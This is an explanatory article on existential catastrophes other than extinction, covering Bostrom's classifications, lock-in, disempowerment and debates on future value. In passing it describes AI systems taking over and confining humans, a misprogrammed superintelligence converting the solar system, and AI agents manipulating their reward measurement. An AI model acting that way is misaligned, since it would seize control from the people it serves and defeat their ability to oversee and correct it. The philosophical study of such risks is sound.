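# Kinds of existential catastrophe other than human extinction

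## What is an existential catastrophe, and why is extinction only one kind?

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently destroys most of what that life could have become. Human extinction is the example most people think of, but philosophers who study the subject also count other outcomes, including some in which nobody dies early.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, gives two examples of existential catastrophe in which humanity survives. In the first, a single dictatorship takes permanent control of the whole world, and people live under it for as long as the Earth can support them. In the second, machines far more capable than humans take over and put the planet to worthless uses, but set aside a reserve for *Homo sapiens*, much as people have done for giant pandas. Humans are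 safe from extinction in both cases, possibly safer than they are now, but nearly everything their descendants might have done or enjoyed is lost.

### Bostrom's definition and the grid behind it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This original definition therefore included catastrophes that leave survivors.

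An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, so a risk can exist even if the catastrophe turns out to be impossible. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time. Writers often blur the distinction. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, cites a paper that gives each of certain pandemics a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". It is unclear whether that number is the chance of a catastrophe or the chance of creating a further risk of one.

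Bostrom reached the definition by sorting risks of every size, from car theft upwards, on two scales. Scope is the number of people at risk, and intensity is how badly each of them would fare. (Probability is a third scale, which Bostrom leaves off the grid.)

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
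| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom calls a harm "terminal" if it either kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they have far less chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. For one person, that could be death, a permanent severe brain injury or a lifetime in prison. For a whole people, it could be permanent enslavement. A prisoner serving a life sentence may live to ninety in good health, but permanently loses family, work, travel and whatever else he or she would have chosen. An existential catastrophe that humanity survives is the same kind of loss on the scale of humankind.

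Whether a catastrophe is existential depends heavily on how long it lasts. Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade, and a temporary global dark age as endurable, since humanity could eventually recover from them. A Reich that never ended would be terminal, even if it treated its subjects the same way every year. Bostrom also divides existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, of which only bangs are sudden extinctions.

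### Extinction without catastrophe

*Beyond Existential Risk* claims that extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers the simplest definition, that an existential catastrophe is human extinction, and finds two problems with it.

The first problem with defining existential catastrophe as human extinction is that humans will inevitably die out, if only because the universe will run down. If they lasted as long as thermodynamics allows, their extinction would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision, so the definition should only count premature extinction. The second problem is that the definition focuses on one species. *Homo sapiens* might evolve into another species, or be replaced by genetically enhanced descendants or artificial minds.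 Greaves thinks this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, as long as the successors have the properties that made humans special, which Greaves takes to be intelligence and sentience (the capacity for well-being).

The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* includes an example of this among its twelve futures with advanced AI. In "Descendants", as Ariel Conn (2017) summarises it in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit, and the last humans feel like proud parents of a child who will outdo them. Despite their pride, this might be a catastrophe if the machines felt nothing, because the humans would have handed the world to beings with no well-being. Greaves allows that even then the outcome might not be a catastrophe, since unfeeling machines might go on to create large numbers of other beings who do feel and whose lives go well.

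Because of cases like these, "humanity" has a broad sense in this literature. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, uses it to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, because there is no reason to expect a biological category to match what we have reason to value. A world without *Homo sapiens* could then still contain humanity. Bostrom even suggests that permanently ruling out any such transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. He always counts the premature extinction of humanity in the broad sense as an existential catastrophe, even where some theory of value would judge it fairly benign. So the extinction of *Homo sapiens* need not be an existential catastrophe, but the extinction of humanity in the broad sense is one unless it comes late.

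### Catastrophe without extinction

Greaves also lists outcomes that a definition based on extinction would miss. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population that lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilization. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to keep the whole world permanently in misery. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without making extinction happen sooner.

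In an existential catastrophe other than extinction, people survive but humanity loses its potential, meaning the value of the futures still open to it. People disagree about how to measure that value. The loss can be hard to see when it happens. Convergence Analysis quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child may be perfectly happy at the time, even though the decision may have set a ruinous course for the rest of its life.

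"Lock-in" usually means the point at which values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes the loss of potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Past dictatorships ended when the dictator died, lost a war or faced a revolt. One reason a future dictatorship could last, according to *Beyond Existential Risk*, is that an AI system enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and reload old versions to check that its goals had not drifted. A dictator would not need such a system at the start. Ten secure years might be enough to develop the means of holding on for twenty more, and those twenty might be enough to build the AI. Lock-in is itself neutral, since good institutions could also become permanent.

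How we define an existential catastrophe affects when we say it happened. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord imagine a regime that takes over the Earth, prevents all rebellion by mass surveillance and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Defining the catastrophe as extinction would date it to the eruption, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord date it to when the regime became inescapable, because from then on it was only a matter of time before something killed everyone.

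In a zoo-keeping outcome, AI keeps humans alive under its management, like pandas in a reserve, and they have no control over their future. In Tegmark's "Zookeeper" scenario, as Conn summarizes it, the captives feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Captives in other versions might be content. Either way, they have undergone disempowerment, the loss of meaningful influence over the course of civilization. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint from extinction and irreversible collapse, one that need not begin with an acute disaster.

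Wireheading is a more confusing term because people use it for two different things. It comes from experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate their pleasure centres through electrodes implanted in their brains. According to AISafety.info's introductory article *What is “wireheading”?*, some rats kept pressing until they died of hunger or thirst. In AI research, the term is applied to AI systems. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses it for an agent that manipulates the mechanism measuring its reward, so that its score rises without its work improving.

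In the other sense of wireheading, humans are in the rat's position, and only this sense describes a possible fate of humanity. An AI instructed to make humans happy might pump them full of heroin or find a more refined way to keep them feeling good. Alignment Forum's *Wireheading*, an encyclopedia entry, describes a civilization of people "blissing out" all day while robots feed and maintain them, with no art, love or scientific discovery. Whether this would be a loss depends on whether anything besides pleasure has value, and AISafety.info concedes that some pure hedonists would say nothing does.

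### Where most of the loss lies

Why put a world full of living people in the same category as a dead one? The argument starts from a thought experiment that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984, and which Bostrom quotes in the 2013 paper. Compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the people now alive.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared three outcomes, which were peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two differences is greater. He believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater, though he thought most people would pick the difference between peace and the 99% war.

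With eight billion people alive, a catastrophe that killed 99% of them would kill 7.92 billion, and killing the remaining 1% would add 80 million deaths. The second step can still be the greater loss because it also prevents the lives of everyone who would have come later. Parfit pointed out that the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization is only a few thousand years old. Bostrom calculates that a billion people at a time, for a billion years, comes to 10^18 years of life, or about 10^16 lives if each lasts a century. That is more than a million future lives for every person living today, without counting anyone who might live on other planets.

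In Parfit's comparison, the war that kills 99% of people is relatively mild because the survivors can rebuild. Suppose instead that they never recover, and the population stays at ten million subsistence farmers for the same billion years. That future contains one hundredth of the life-years in Bostrom's sum, and the lives are poorer. Although humanity survives, this is much closer in badness to Parfit's third outcome, extinction, than to his second, the war with recovery. The dictatorship may leave the population as large as ever but make each life much less worth living. If quality counts as well as number, the reasoning that makes extinction so bad applies to both cases, and Bostrom accordingly treats survivable failures as comparable in seriousness to extinction.

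This reasoning assumes, as Bostrom states, that lives usually have positive value, that the values of separate lives add up, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. Many philosophers reject at least one of these assumptions. Greaves mentions "person-affecting" views, on which, roughly, an outcome can only be bad if it is bad for someone. On these views, it is unclear whether it is bad if future people never come to exist. Other views give strong priority to preventing suffering, and some writers think humans harm other animals so much that an early end to humanity would be an improvement. Greaves observes that most of these dissenters would still want a word for a permanent totalitarian takeover and would still call it a catastrophe. They may doubt that extinction would be a catastrophe while regarding an outcome that humanity survives as the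 clearest case of one.

The public seems to reason as Parfit expected. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of his comparison to a British sample, with 80% killed instead of 99%. Among the 213 people in the control group who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the step to extinction was the bigger one. The share rose to 50% among people reminded that survivors could go on to a long future, and to 77% among those told that this future would be far better than the present. An American sample showed the same pattern at somewhat lower levels. These results suggest that many people care about the quality of the future once someone draws their attention to it, and the case for treating some survivable catastrophes as existential depends on that concern. The support is indirect because none of the versions described survivors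 who never recover, so the study doesn't show where people would rank that outcome.

### Genocide as a "local" harm

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes Bostrom on moral grounds for classing genocide as a local harm in his grid and for defining "existential" so narrowly that no atrocity in recorded history qualifies. The chapter sees callousness in Bostrom's statement that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst wars and epidemics so far are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". It also cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who observes that Indigenous peoples have already lived through much of what others dread from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration.

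Part of Bostrom's possible reply is in his 2002 paper, where he writes that to call a global risk endurable "is evidently not to say that it is acceptable or not very serious". The ten-year Reich that humanity could survive might be terminal for the groups it persecuted. Bostrom's own example of a local terminal harm is the annihilation of several Native American nations. The grid sorts harms by their effect on humanity's entire future, so someone can accept it and still hold that genocide is among the worst things people do.

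That reply defends the classification better than it defends the ranking Bostrom bases on it. The 2013 paper states that, at equal probability, existential risks are more serious than risks of any other kind, and this depends on the assumptions about future lives. Bostrom supports his remark about ripples with the claim that past disasters have not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness, but the definition does not depend on that remark.

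*Endgame Philosophy* also makes a second argument, which accepts Bostrom's definition and uses it to challenge the grid. It argues that people who commit genocide want to permanently eliminate some ways of being human and impose others, drawing on Hannah Arendt's description of the concentration camps as laboratories for testing changes in human nature. A permanent constraint on what humans can be, the chapter argues, is exactly what Bostrom says an existential risk threatens. The permanence is hard to deny, since the futures a murdered people would have made are lost forever. But the definition also requires a drastic loss for humanity as a whole, and even a complete genocide doesn't obviously meet that condition if it leaves most of the world's peoples with their prospects intact. A genocidal regime that conquered the world and could never be overthrown would meet the definition as it stands.

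## How did the first scheme divide bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers?

In the 2002 paper that introduced the concept of existential risk, Bostrom sorted the risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Two of the names echo T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper". All four appear in the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman.

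Three of the classes depend on the idea of "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society in which technology has given people much longer lives and much greater physical and mental powers than ours.

| Class | Does posthumanity arise? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | It makes no difference | A relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, ends Earth-originating intelligent life |
| Crunch | Never | Human life continues in some form but can no longer develop into posthumanity |
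| Shriek | Yes, in some form | The result is "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable" |
| Whimper | Yes | Posthuman civilization evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until what we value has disappeared or survives only as a tiny fraction of what was possible |

### Bangs

Bostrom listed the bangs roughly in order of likelihood, as a basis for discussion. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, in which someone releases self-replicating, bacteria-sized machines that eat or poison the biosphere or block out the sun. Nuclear war came next, followed by the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and whoever runs it turns it off.

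A badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than humans, came fourth. In Bostrom's example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Engineered viruses and nanotechnology accidents ranked lower, and physics experiments, natural disease, asteroids and runaway global warming came last.

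Even the definition of a bang makes a value judgment, because it assumes that being alive is no worse than not being alive. Some people, including Schopenhauer, have argued that it would be better not to exist. Bostrom accepts that if they were right, humanity's collective suicide would not be an existential disaster.

### Crunches

The simplest crunch begins with a collapse that some people survive. Their descendants might never regain our level of technology, because we have already used up the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to reach. Bostrom adds that rebuilding would be easier if plenty of information about our technology survived.

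In another crunch, society stops developing without collapsing. A religious or ecological movement might dominate the world and use advanced surveillance or mind control to protect its government from revolt. Bostrom's example is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), in which a world state breeds its citizens in castes, keeps them content with a drug and suppresses science that might disturb this order. Development could also stop without a world government. Many regions struggle to build institutions that support growth, and in many places progress has stood still or gone backwards for long periods.

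Bostrom also lists "dysgenic" pressures. If intellectually talented people have fewer children, the species might slowly lose the abilities civilization needs. He gives three reasons to discount this risk. IQ scores rose dramatically during the twentieth century, though it was unclear whether this reflected real gains in important abilities. Genetic engineering might soon let parents choose genes associated with intelligence. And natural selection in humans is so slow that other developments would almost certainly make the question irrelevant first.

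The last crunch Bostrom names is technological arrest, in which becoming posthuman turns out to be too difficult and we never do it. He concludes that without technology we would have no chance of avoiding an existential disaster, because failing to develop it would itself be one. This follows purely from his definition of a crunch.

An obvious objection to that definition is that it counts some futures that seem good as disasters. Suppose ten billion people live in peace, health and freedom for as long as the Earth lasts, but never become posthuman. Under the 2002 definitions their world is a crunch, even though some people would be glad to live in it. In *Classifying Extinction Risks*, written for the Lifeboat Foundation, Anissimov considers Bostrom's scheme among the most complete available, but thinks its reliance on posthumanity "locks people out of the discussion".

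Anissimov prefers a scale by the futurist Jamais Cascio, which grades disasters by how much they destroy, from a regional catastrophe up to the elimination of the planet. People can use it without accepting any claims about posthumanity. But it doesn't cover a permanent world dictatorship that leaves cities, people and wildlife intact.

### Shrieks

The first shriek on Bostrom's list begins with an "upload", a mind transferred from a brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's workings. An upload could run faster than a biological brain and add computing power to itself. It might also work out how to improve its own design, and the improved version would be better at making further improvements. If this happened suddenly, one upload could become superhuman while everyone else stayed roughly the same. It could then stop anyone else from doing the same, and the posthuman world would reflect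 the preferences of a single egoist.

A flawed superintelligence could take over in much the same way and carry out the faulty goals its makers had given it. The third shriek is a repressive world government that allows only a small part of the good things a posthuman world could contain. A small group might establish one by controlling the first superintelligence and choosing its goals.

Bostrom concedes that we can't tell which futures are shrieks unless we know what is desirable. Bloom, Pace and colleagues accordingly call the class "mainly undefined" in *Existential risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum. Bostrom argues that some scenarios would still count as shrieks on most reasonable views of what is desirable. This is convincing for the egoistic upload, since hardly anyone else would choose to live in its private universe. It is less convincing for the repressive government,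 which Bostrom describes as acting on "mistaken religious or ethical convictions", because people who share those convictions would call the same future a success.

### Whimpers, and the evolution of worthless success

Bostrom's main example of a whimper is an evolutionary process in which civilization keeps growing while the things that make it worth having disappear. In an appendix to the 2002 paper, he sets out the argument in eleven steps and calls it a "suggestive narrative" rather than a proof.

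The argument begins with the claim that evolution is not guaranteed to lead to better or more complex forms of life. Our own existence is weak evidence that it does, because any creature that wonders about evolution must come from a lineage that produced thinkers. Humans are still evolving, but slowly, because a generation takes at least about fifteen years. Uploads and intelligent machines could evolve very fast, because they could copy themselves almost instantly, given the resources, and redesign themselves as soon as they foresaw a competitive disadvantage.

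The activities we value might not help agents compete in such a world. Agents who spend some of their resources on unproductive activities, whom Bostrom calls "hobbyists", would be at a disadvantage against agents who spend nothing on them. Bostrom argues that even play, which seems unproductive, evolved because it was useful to our ancestors, and that nothing guarantees that what is useful in the future will be anything we value, or even that it will involve consciousness.

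The hobbyists' fate depends on property rights. If everyone's property is secure, the hobbyists' wealth can keep growing while their share of the total shrinks. For example, if they and their more efficient rivals start with equal wealth, and the hobbyists' wealth grows by 1% a year while their rivals' grows by 2%, then after a thousand years the hobbyists are about 21,000 times richer than they were, but their rivals own about 19,000 times as much as they do. Bostrom says this may or may not be a whimper, depending on how much potential is lost. If property is not secure, the rivals can take what the hobbyists have, and the hobbyists may die out.

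Society could try to protect them by taxing everyone else. But a society that did this would fall behind one that did not, so the policy works only if it applies everywhere. Bostrom concludes that the only way to escape this competition may be a "singleton", a world with a single independent agent at its highest level of organization. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, and could contain many groups and ways of life. If none forms, and competition doesn't happen to favour what we value, the result may be a whimper.

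Bostrom's companion paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two ways this could happen. In one, uploads find it efficient to replace their own faculties with specialized modules, one task at a time, until no complete person, and possibly nothing conscious, remains. Consciousness could disappear this way even if it did no harm, as long as the most efficient way to do each job left it out. In the other, minds remain conscious but do only dreary work, because those who still joke, dance or make friends have lost out to those who don't. Economic output could keep rising in both cases, so a society that judged itself by output would see no sign of trouble.

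### The race for the stars

The second source of whimpers is a race to colonize space. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, gives an economic model of such a race. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there and launch N "seeds" towards other oases. The journey is dangerous, and they must launch A seeds for one to survive on average. Each colony therefore founds

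G = N / A

new colonies. If each jump covers a distance x and takes a time T, including the time spent building up resources, the frontier advances at a speed of x / T. The colonists at the very front will be those whose strategy makes x / T as large as possible while keeping G at 1 or more.

The reason is selection. If the leading colonies each founded two new ones, some could launch earlier or aim further, accepting more losses without dying out. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would form the new front. This continues until the colonies have nothing left to trade for speed, at which point each founds one other on average and loses nearly every seed it launches. According to Hanson, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth only as much as a million that penetrate twice as well.

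Bostrom takes from Hanson the fear that colonists who spend everything on further colonization will use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. Hardly anyone uses the resources to live well in Hanson's model either, but there large quiet regions behind the colonization front remain full of unused resources, because few colonists stay behind and the stragglers hurry to catch up.

Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of unclaimed oases, that colonies act independently, that their values vary enough for selection to work, and that the race lasts long enough for selection to dominate. He says these are not the only reasonable assumptions. Hanson (2008) later writes that what our descendants do will depend on how strongly they coordinate.

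Bostrom's remaining whimper is conquest by hostile aliens with better technology. He calls it a whimper rather than a bang because our civilization might be so large by the time we met them that destroying it would take a long time. He thinks we can safely leave the problem to future generations, since we can do nothing about it now.

### How likely is an evolutionary whimper?

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* is the fullest of these later discussions of the evolutionary argument. It covers any future that competition shapes in a way almost nobody would have chosen. The historical precedent is agriculture. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer, though no one had decided that humanity should farm.

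The precedent supports the claim that competition can override what people want. It gives less support to the claim that the long-run result will be bad, since, as Assadi also points out, most people today are rich, healthy and literate by historical standards. Assadi suspects that modern life makes competition look weaker than it is. Most people now live well above subsistence, and technology changes too quickly for selection to settle on the practices best suited to any one stage. Both conditions may end if growth and invention reach their limits.

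Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a lasting advantage of defence over attack. If such a future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability is at least the probability that they are all missing. That would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, for someone who gave each a 50% chance of being missing, given that the previous ones were. This ignores the chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first, which would lower the figure. The calculation shows how confident someone must be in at least one of these safeguards to dismiss the danger, but its inputs are guesses.

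The possibility of a defensive advantage weakens Bostrom's suggestion that only a singleton could help. A group that cares about art or friendship could compete as ruthlessly as anyone while territory was still available, then turn to what it valued once nobody could take its territory away. Planning to do this need not slow the group down much while it competes. Assadi notes that the expansion of the universe will eventually cut groups of galaxies off from one another, which might make such security possible. The group would, however, have to wait an extremely long time and keep its values unchanged through the competitive period.

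Even an unchosen future might not be an existential catastrophe, because the loss has to be drastic. Assadi argues that what helps an agent compete and what is morally good are different properties, so it would be strange if they always coincided. If the best possible futures are also many times better than merely good ones, a small mismatch could lose a great deal of value. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

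A world government strong enough to stop competition could become a global tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a totalitarian world state would have no rivals to keep up with, and that stagnation might be its safest way to stay in power. Bostrom would class that outcome as a crunch, so trying to prevent a whimper could cause a different existential catastrophe.

### The odds Bostrom gave in 2002

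Bostrom wrote that setting the probability of an existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He presented this as a subjective opinion and gave no time frame. The figure covers all four classes, so it is not an estimate of the chance of extinction alone.

He also thought crunches seemed much less likely than bangs, though they would deserve a closer look if technological and economic progress slowed substantially. Shrieks appeared to have "substantial probability", and he thought the evolutionary whimper should weigh heavily in long-term strategy. He made these judgments in 2002, when he ranked nanotechnology and nuclear war above superintelligence as likely causes of a bang.

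Bostrom relied partly on indirect arguments to reach 25%, rather than adding up the scenarios. One argument starts from the absence of any sign of alien civilizations. Some step between a planet like ours and a civilization visible across space must be extremely improbable, and that step could still be ahead of us. But he thought the biological evidence was consistent with our having already passed it, so the argument offered only "subtle hints".

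In another indirect argument, Bostrom claimed that anyone who believes we are not living in a simulation must accept either that we will almost certainly never become posthuman, or that almost no posthuman civilization contains individuals who run large numbers of simulations of their ancestors. He inferred that a posthuman world full of free, wealthy individuals with human-like motives was less likely than it might seem. These arguments give some reason for pessimism, but neither supports 25% or any other particular figure. Bostrom added that even a risk of about 1% would deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake.

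### Cases that fit two classes, or none

The four definitions mix three criteria. Bangs and whimpers differ in speed, crunches and shrieks differ in how far humanity develops, and shrieks and whimpers count as failures because of a value judgment. A single case can therefore meet more than one definition.

Badly programmed superintelligence appears on the lists of both bangs and shrieks. In a popular guide to the scheme, Moore (2016) explains that in the bang the AI destroys humanity, while in the shriek it rules humanity forever and makes people miserable, much like the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". On this reading, the two listings don't contradict each other, because the same programming mistake can have either outcome.

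Moore's explanation works for the lists, but the definitions still make some cases hard to classify. The AI that turned the solar system into a calculator leaves everyone dead, which sounds like a bang. But a bang has to end Earth-originating intelligent life, and the AI is itself intelligent and came from Earth. This problem is harder to dismiss because Bostrom writes in a footnote that a superintelligence holding humanity back indefinitely would be a shriek unless it were too limited to "count as some form of posthumanity". An AI that can rebuild the solar system is hardly limited. If it counts as posthumanity and devotes everything to one calculation, Bostrom's own example of an AI bang looks like a shriek.

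The alternative is to say that no such machine counts as posthuman. This fits Bostrom's definition of posthumans as beings that we might one day become, since no human became the calculator. But then Moore's miserable humans are in a crunch, not a shriek, because they survive and no one in their world is posthuman. Each reading of "posthumanity" moves one of the standard examples into another class. The same ambiguity affects zoo-keeping outcomes, in which an AI keeps humans alive.

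Whether a static regime causes a crunch or a shriek depends on when it takes power. A theocracy that conquers the world and bans further technology causes a crunch. If the same theocracy took over a century later, after people had become posthuman, it would cause a shriek. *Brave New World* is a crunch on these definitions because its government has halted development. Most readers object instead that the novel's people are content without being free or having any deep attachments. This objection is about value, which the definition of a crunch doesn't mention, and it applies equally to wireheading.

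Some cases fit none of the four categories. Suppose the human birth rate fell slowly until, after many centuries, the last person died. This would be too gradual for a bang. It would not be a crunch, because human life continues in a crunch, or a shriek or whimper, because no posthumanity would have arisen. Bostrom mentions a gradual loss of fertility only among the hazards he left off the list of bangs as too unlikely. Alien conquest is also an awkward fit for a whimper, since the definition describes a civilization that evolves in a bad direction, not one attacked from outside.

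Mixing criteria has a practical use. The private universe of an egoistic upload and the end of a long evolutionary decline might be equally worthless, but they call for different precautions. The upload has to be stopped at the moment it breaks away, while the evolutionary process may be impossible to halt once it has begun. The definition of a whimper keeps this distinction by requiring gradual change. Bloom and colleagues describe whimpers as futures in which humanity endures but achieves only a fraction of its potential, which loses the distinction because most shrieks also fit that description. Bostrom replaced the four classes in 2013 with a scheme based on technological maturity.

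### Could an eighty-year delay be a catastrophe?

Delay alone could also be a shriek. Many people alive today very much want not to die and would like to become posthuman. If a large part of what makes a posthuman world desirable is that these particular people are in it, then a delay long enough for almost all of them to die would be a shriek, even if the transition went smoothly and everyone born later had a wonderful life. Bostrom thought eighty years would be long enough, unless life extension improved greatly or many people had their bodies frozen for later revival. He added that, on this view, the 150,000 deaths then occurring every day, about 55 million a year, were already part of an ongoing and potentially existential disaster.

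The conclusion depends entirely on giving special weight to people who are alive now. Bloom and colleagues quote another of Bostrom's papers, *Astronomical Waste*, which takes the view of a utilitarian who counts all future lives equally. For such a person, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is 125,000 times the delay that might be a catastrophe on the other view. The utilitarian should accept almost any delay that makes the transition safer, while someone who gives special weight to the living has a strong reason to hurry.

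Bostrom did not try to resolve the disagreement, but defining "desirable" by reference to people now alive has the strange result that whether an existential catastrophe has happened depends on the date. People in 1900 could have made the same argument about themselves, and almost all of them have since died without becoming posthuman, so by their standard a catastrophe has already happened, even though by ours it has not. Someone who cares especially about the living can avoid this result by counting their deaths as an enormous loss to those people, but not as a reduction in what humanity can still become.

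## What changed when the scheme was rebuilt around technological maturity?

In 2013, Bostrom replaced bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. This changed the main criterion from whether people become posthuman to whether humanity reaches technological maturity, the point at which its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level.

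A mature civilization could presumably redesign human biology, create superintelligent minds and settle space with self-replicating probes. It counts as mature if it could develop and use such technologies quickly and easily once it decided to, even if it never does.

Anyone who knew how a future turned out could find its class by answering these questions:

1. Does humanity reach technological maturity? If so, go to question 3.
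2. Did humanity die out before it could get there? If so, this is human extinction. If humanity survived but never got there, it is permanent stagnation.
3. Did humanity reach maturity in a way that gave it good prospects? If not, and if nobody can put things right, this is flawed realization.
4. Did later events permanently ruin those prospects? If so, this is subsequent ruination. If not, no existential catastrophe has happened.

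Extinction and stagnation can be hard to separate. The sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, and a civilization that never leaves will die out then without having reached technological maturity. Read literally, the definition of human extinction would cover that case too. Bostrom notes that even a "never-ending" cycle of collapses would end in extinction, but he still classes it as stagnation. The classification seems to depend on what held humanity back while it survived.

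The scheme took several years to develop. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) sorted futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. By then, a "posthuman" condition no longer required changing human nature, since enough technology or wealth could transform human life in other ways. *The concept of existential risk*, a draft by Bostrom (2011), already included an improved classification.

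The 2009 paper also gives a reason to treat maturity as the natural end point of technological history. Its "Technological Completion Conjecture" is that if research never effectively stops, humanity will eventually gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. Neglected technologies would arrive late, once general progress had made them easy. The conjecture could be false, since some possible technology might always be too difficult to develop. But if it is true, a civilization that neither dies out nor stops developing will become mature, and the remaining question is what it does then.

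### Three ways to stagnate

Permanent stagnation has three subclasses. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present technology and never regains it. In plateauing, technology levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below technological maturity. In recurrent collapse, civilization falls and recovers again and again.

In an unrecovered collapse, something must keep the survivors from ever rebuilding. Bostrom suggests lost resources and genetic decline, which he had already listed as causes of a crunch, and also a discovery that lets tiny groups bring down civilization and that nobody can erase from human knowledge. In the 2009 paper, he found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humans would survive but could never recover from.

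Plateauing is also hard to explain. The laws of physics don't appear to forbid a posthuman condition. If the obstacle were only a long series of difficult steps, humanity could take them one by one, given enough time. Some technologies might be too complex to build by trial and error, but to explain a plateau, this complexity would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence.

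The remaining explanation is that humanity stops by choice or because its institutions prevent further progress. Bostrom points out that enough people would have to turn against technology, and that a ban would have to reach every country and underground movement and hold for tens of thousands of years or more. A regime might manage this with mind control or total surveillance, but under the 2009 scheme a world with those tools might already count as posthuman. The 2013 scheme avoids this problem because a regime can have powerful tools of control and still be far from technological maturity.

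Recurrent collapse requires a cause that is strong enough to destroy global civilization but too weak to kill everyone. The cause must also work every time, even if the survivors try to learn from their predecessors' mistakes. Bostrom compares this to a carefully calibrated mechanism, like a thermostat, that keeps civilization within a narrow range.

The longer the period we consider, the less likely such a pattern is to last. Suppose that each cycle has the same probability *q* of breaking the pattern. The probability that the pattern survives *n* cycles is

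(1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q* is 5%, the pattern has a 60% chance of lasting ten cycles, but only a 0.6% chance of lasting a hundred. If each cycle takes 10,000 years, a hundred cycles would take a million years, a thousandth of the billion years the Earth should remain habitable. For an even chance of lasting that billion years, *q* would have to be below one in 100,000.

The argument makes endless repetition unlikely, but it doesn't show that humanity would escape an existential catastrophe. The pattern could also end because the survivors of one collapse fail to rebuild, or because a later collapse kills everyone.

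Bostrom applies the same reasoning to plateaus, but it holds only if the chance of escape doesn't shrink too fast. If a regime had a 10% chance of falling in its first century, and that chance halved every century after, it would have about an 81% chance of never falling, however long the Earth lasted. A regime that used surveillance and drugs to make revolt steadily harder might follow this pattern, so a long future gives less protection against a plateau that someone is enforcing.

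Bostrom also mentions a more speculative argument against recurrent collapse. If a typical intelligent species went through many cycles, with similar numbers of people in each, it would be odd for us to find ourselves in the first. The argument depends on the controversial assumption that we can treat our position in history as a random draw.

### Reaching maturity and wasting it

A flawed realization has to be both "dismal", meaning that humanity achieves only a small part of the value it could have achieved, and "irremediable", meaning that nobody can feasibly put it right afterwards.

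In an unconsummated realization, humanity has mature technology but never puts it to good use. Bostrom gives the example of a world in which machines replace biological minds but lack consciousness because of how they were built. This civilization might be immensely rich and capable, but arguably nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. In less extreme cases, some minds are conscious but far fewer than the available resources could support, or vast numbers of minds are much less happy than they could have been. A future might even be full of very happy minds and still lack something else that matters a great deal.

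An ephemeral realization starts well but is bound to decline. For example, a civilization might reach technological maturity while divided into factions, having lost its last chance to unite them. Competition among the factions could then slowly wear away what they valued. Bostrom puts both the evolutionary decline and the wasteful race for the stars in this category, though in 2002 he called them whimpers.

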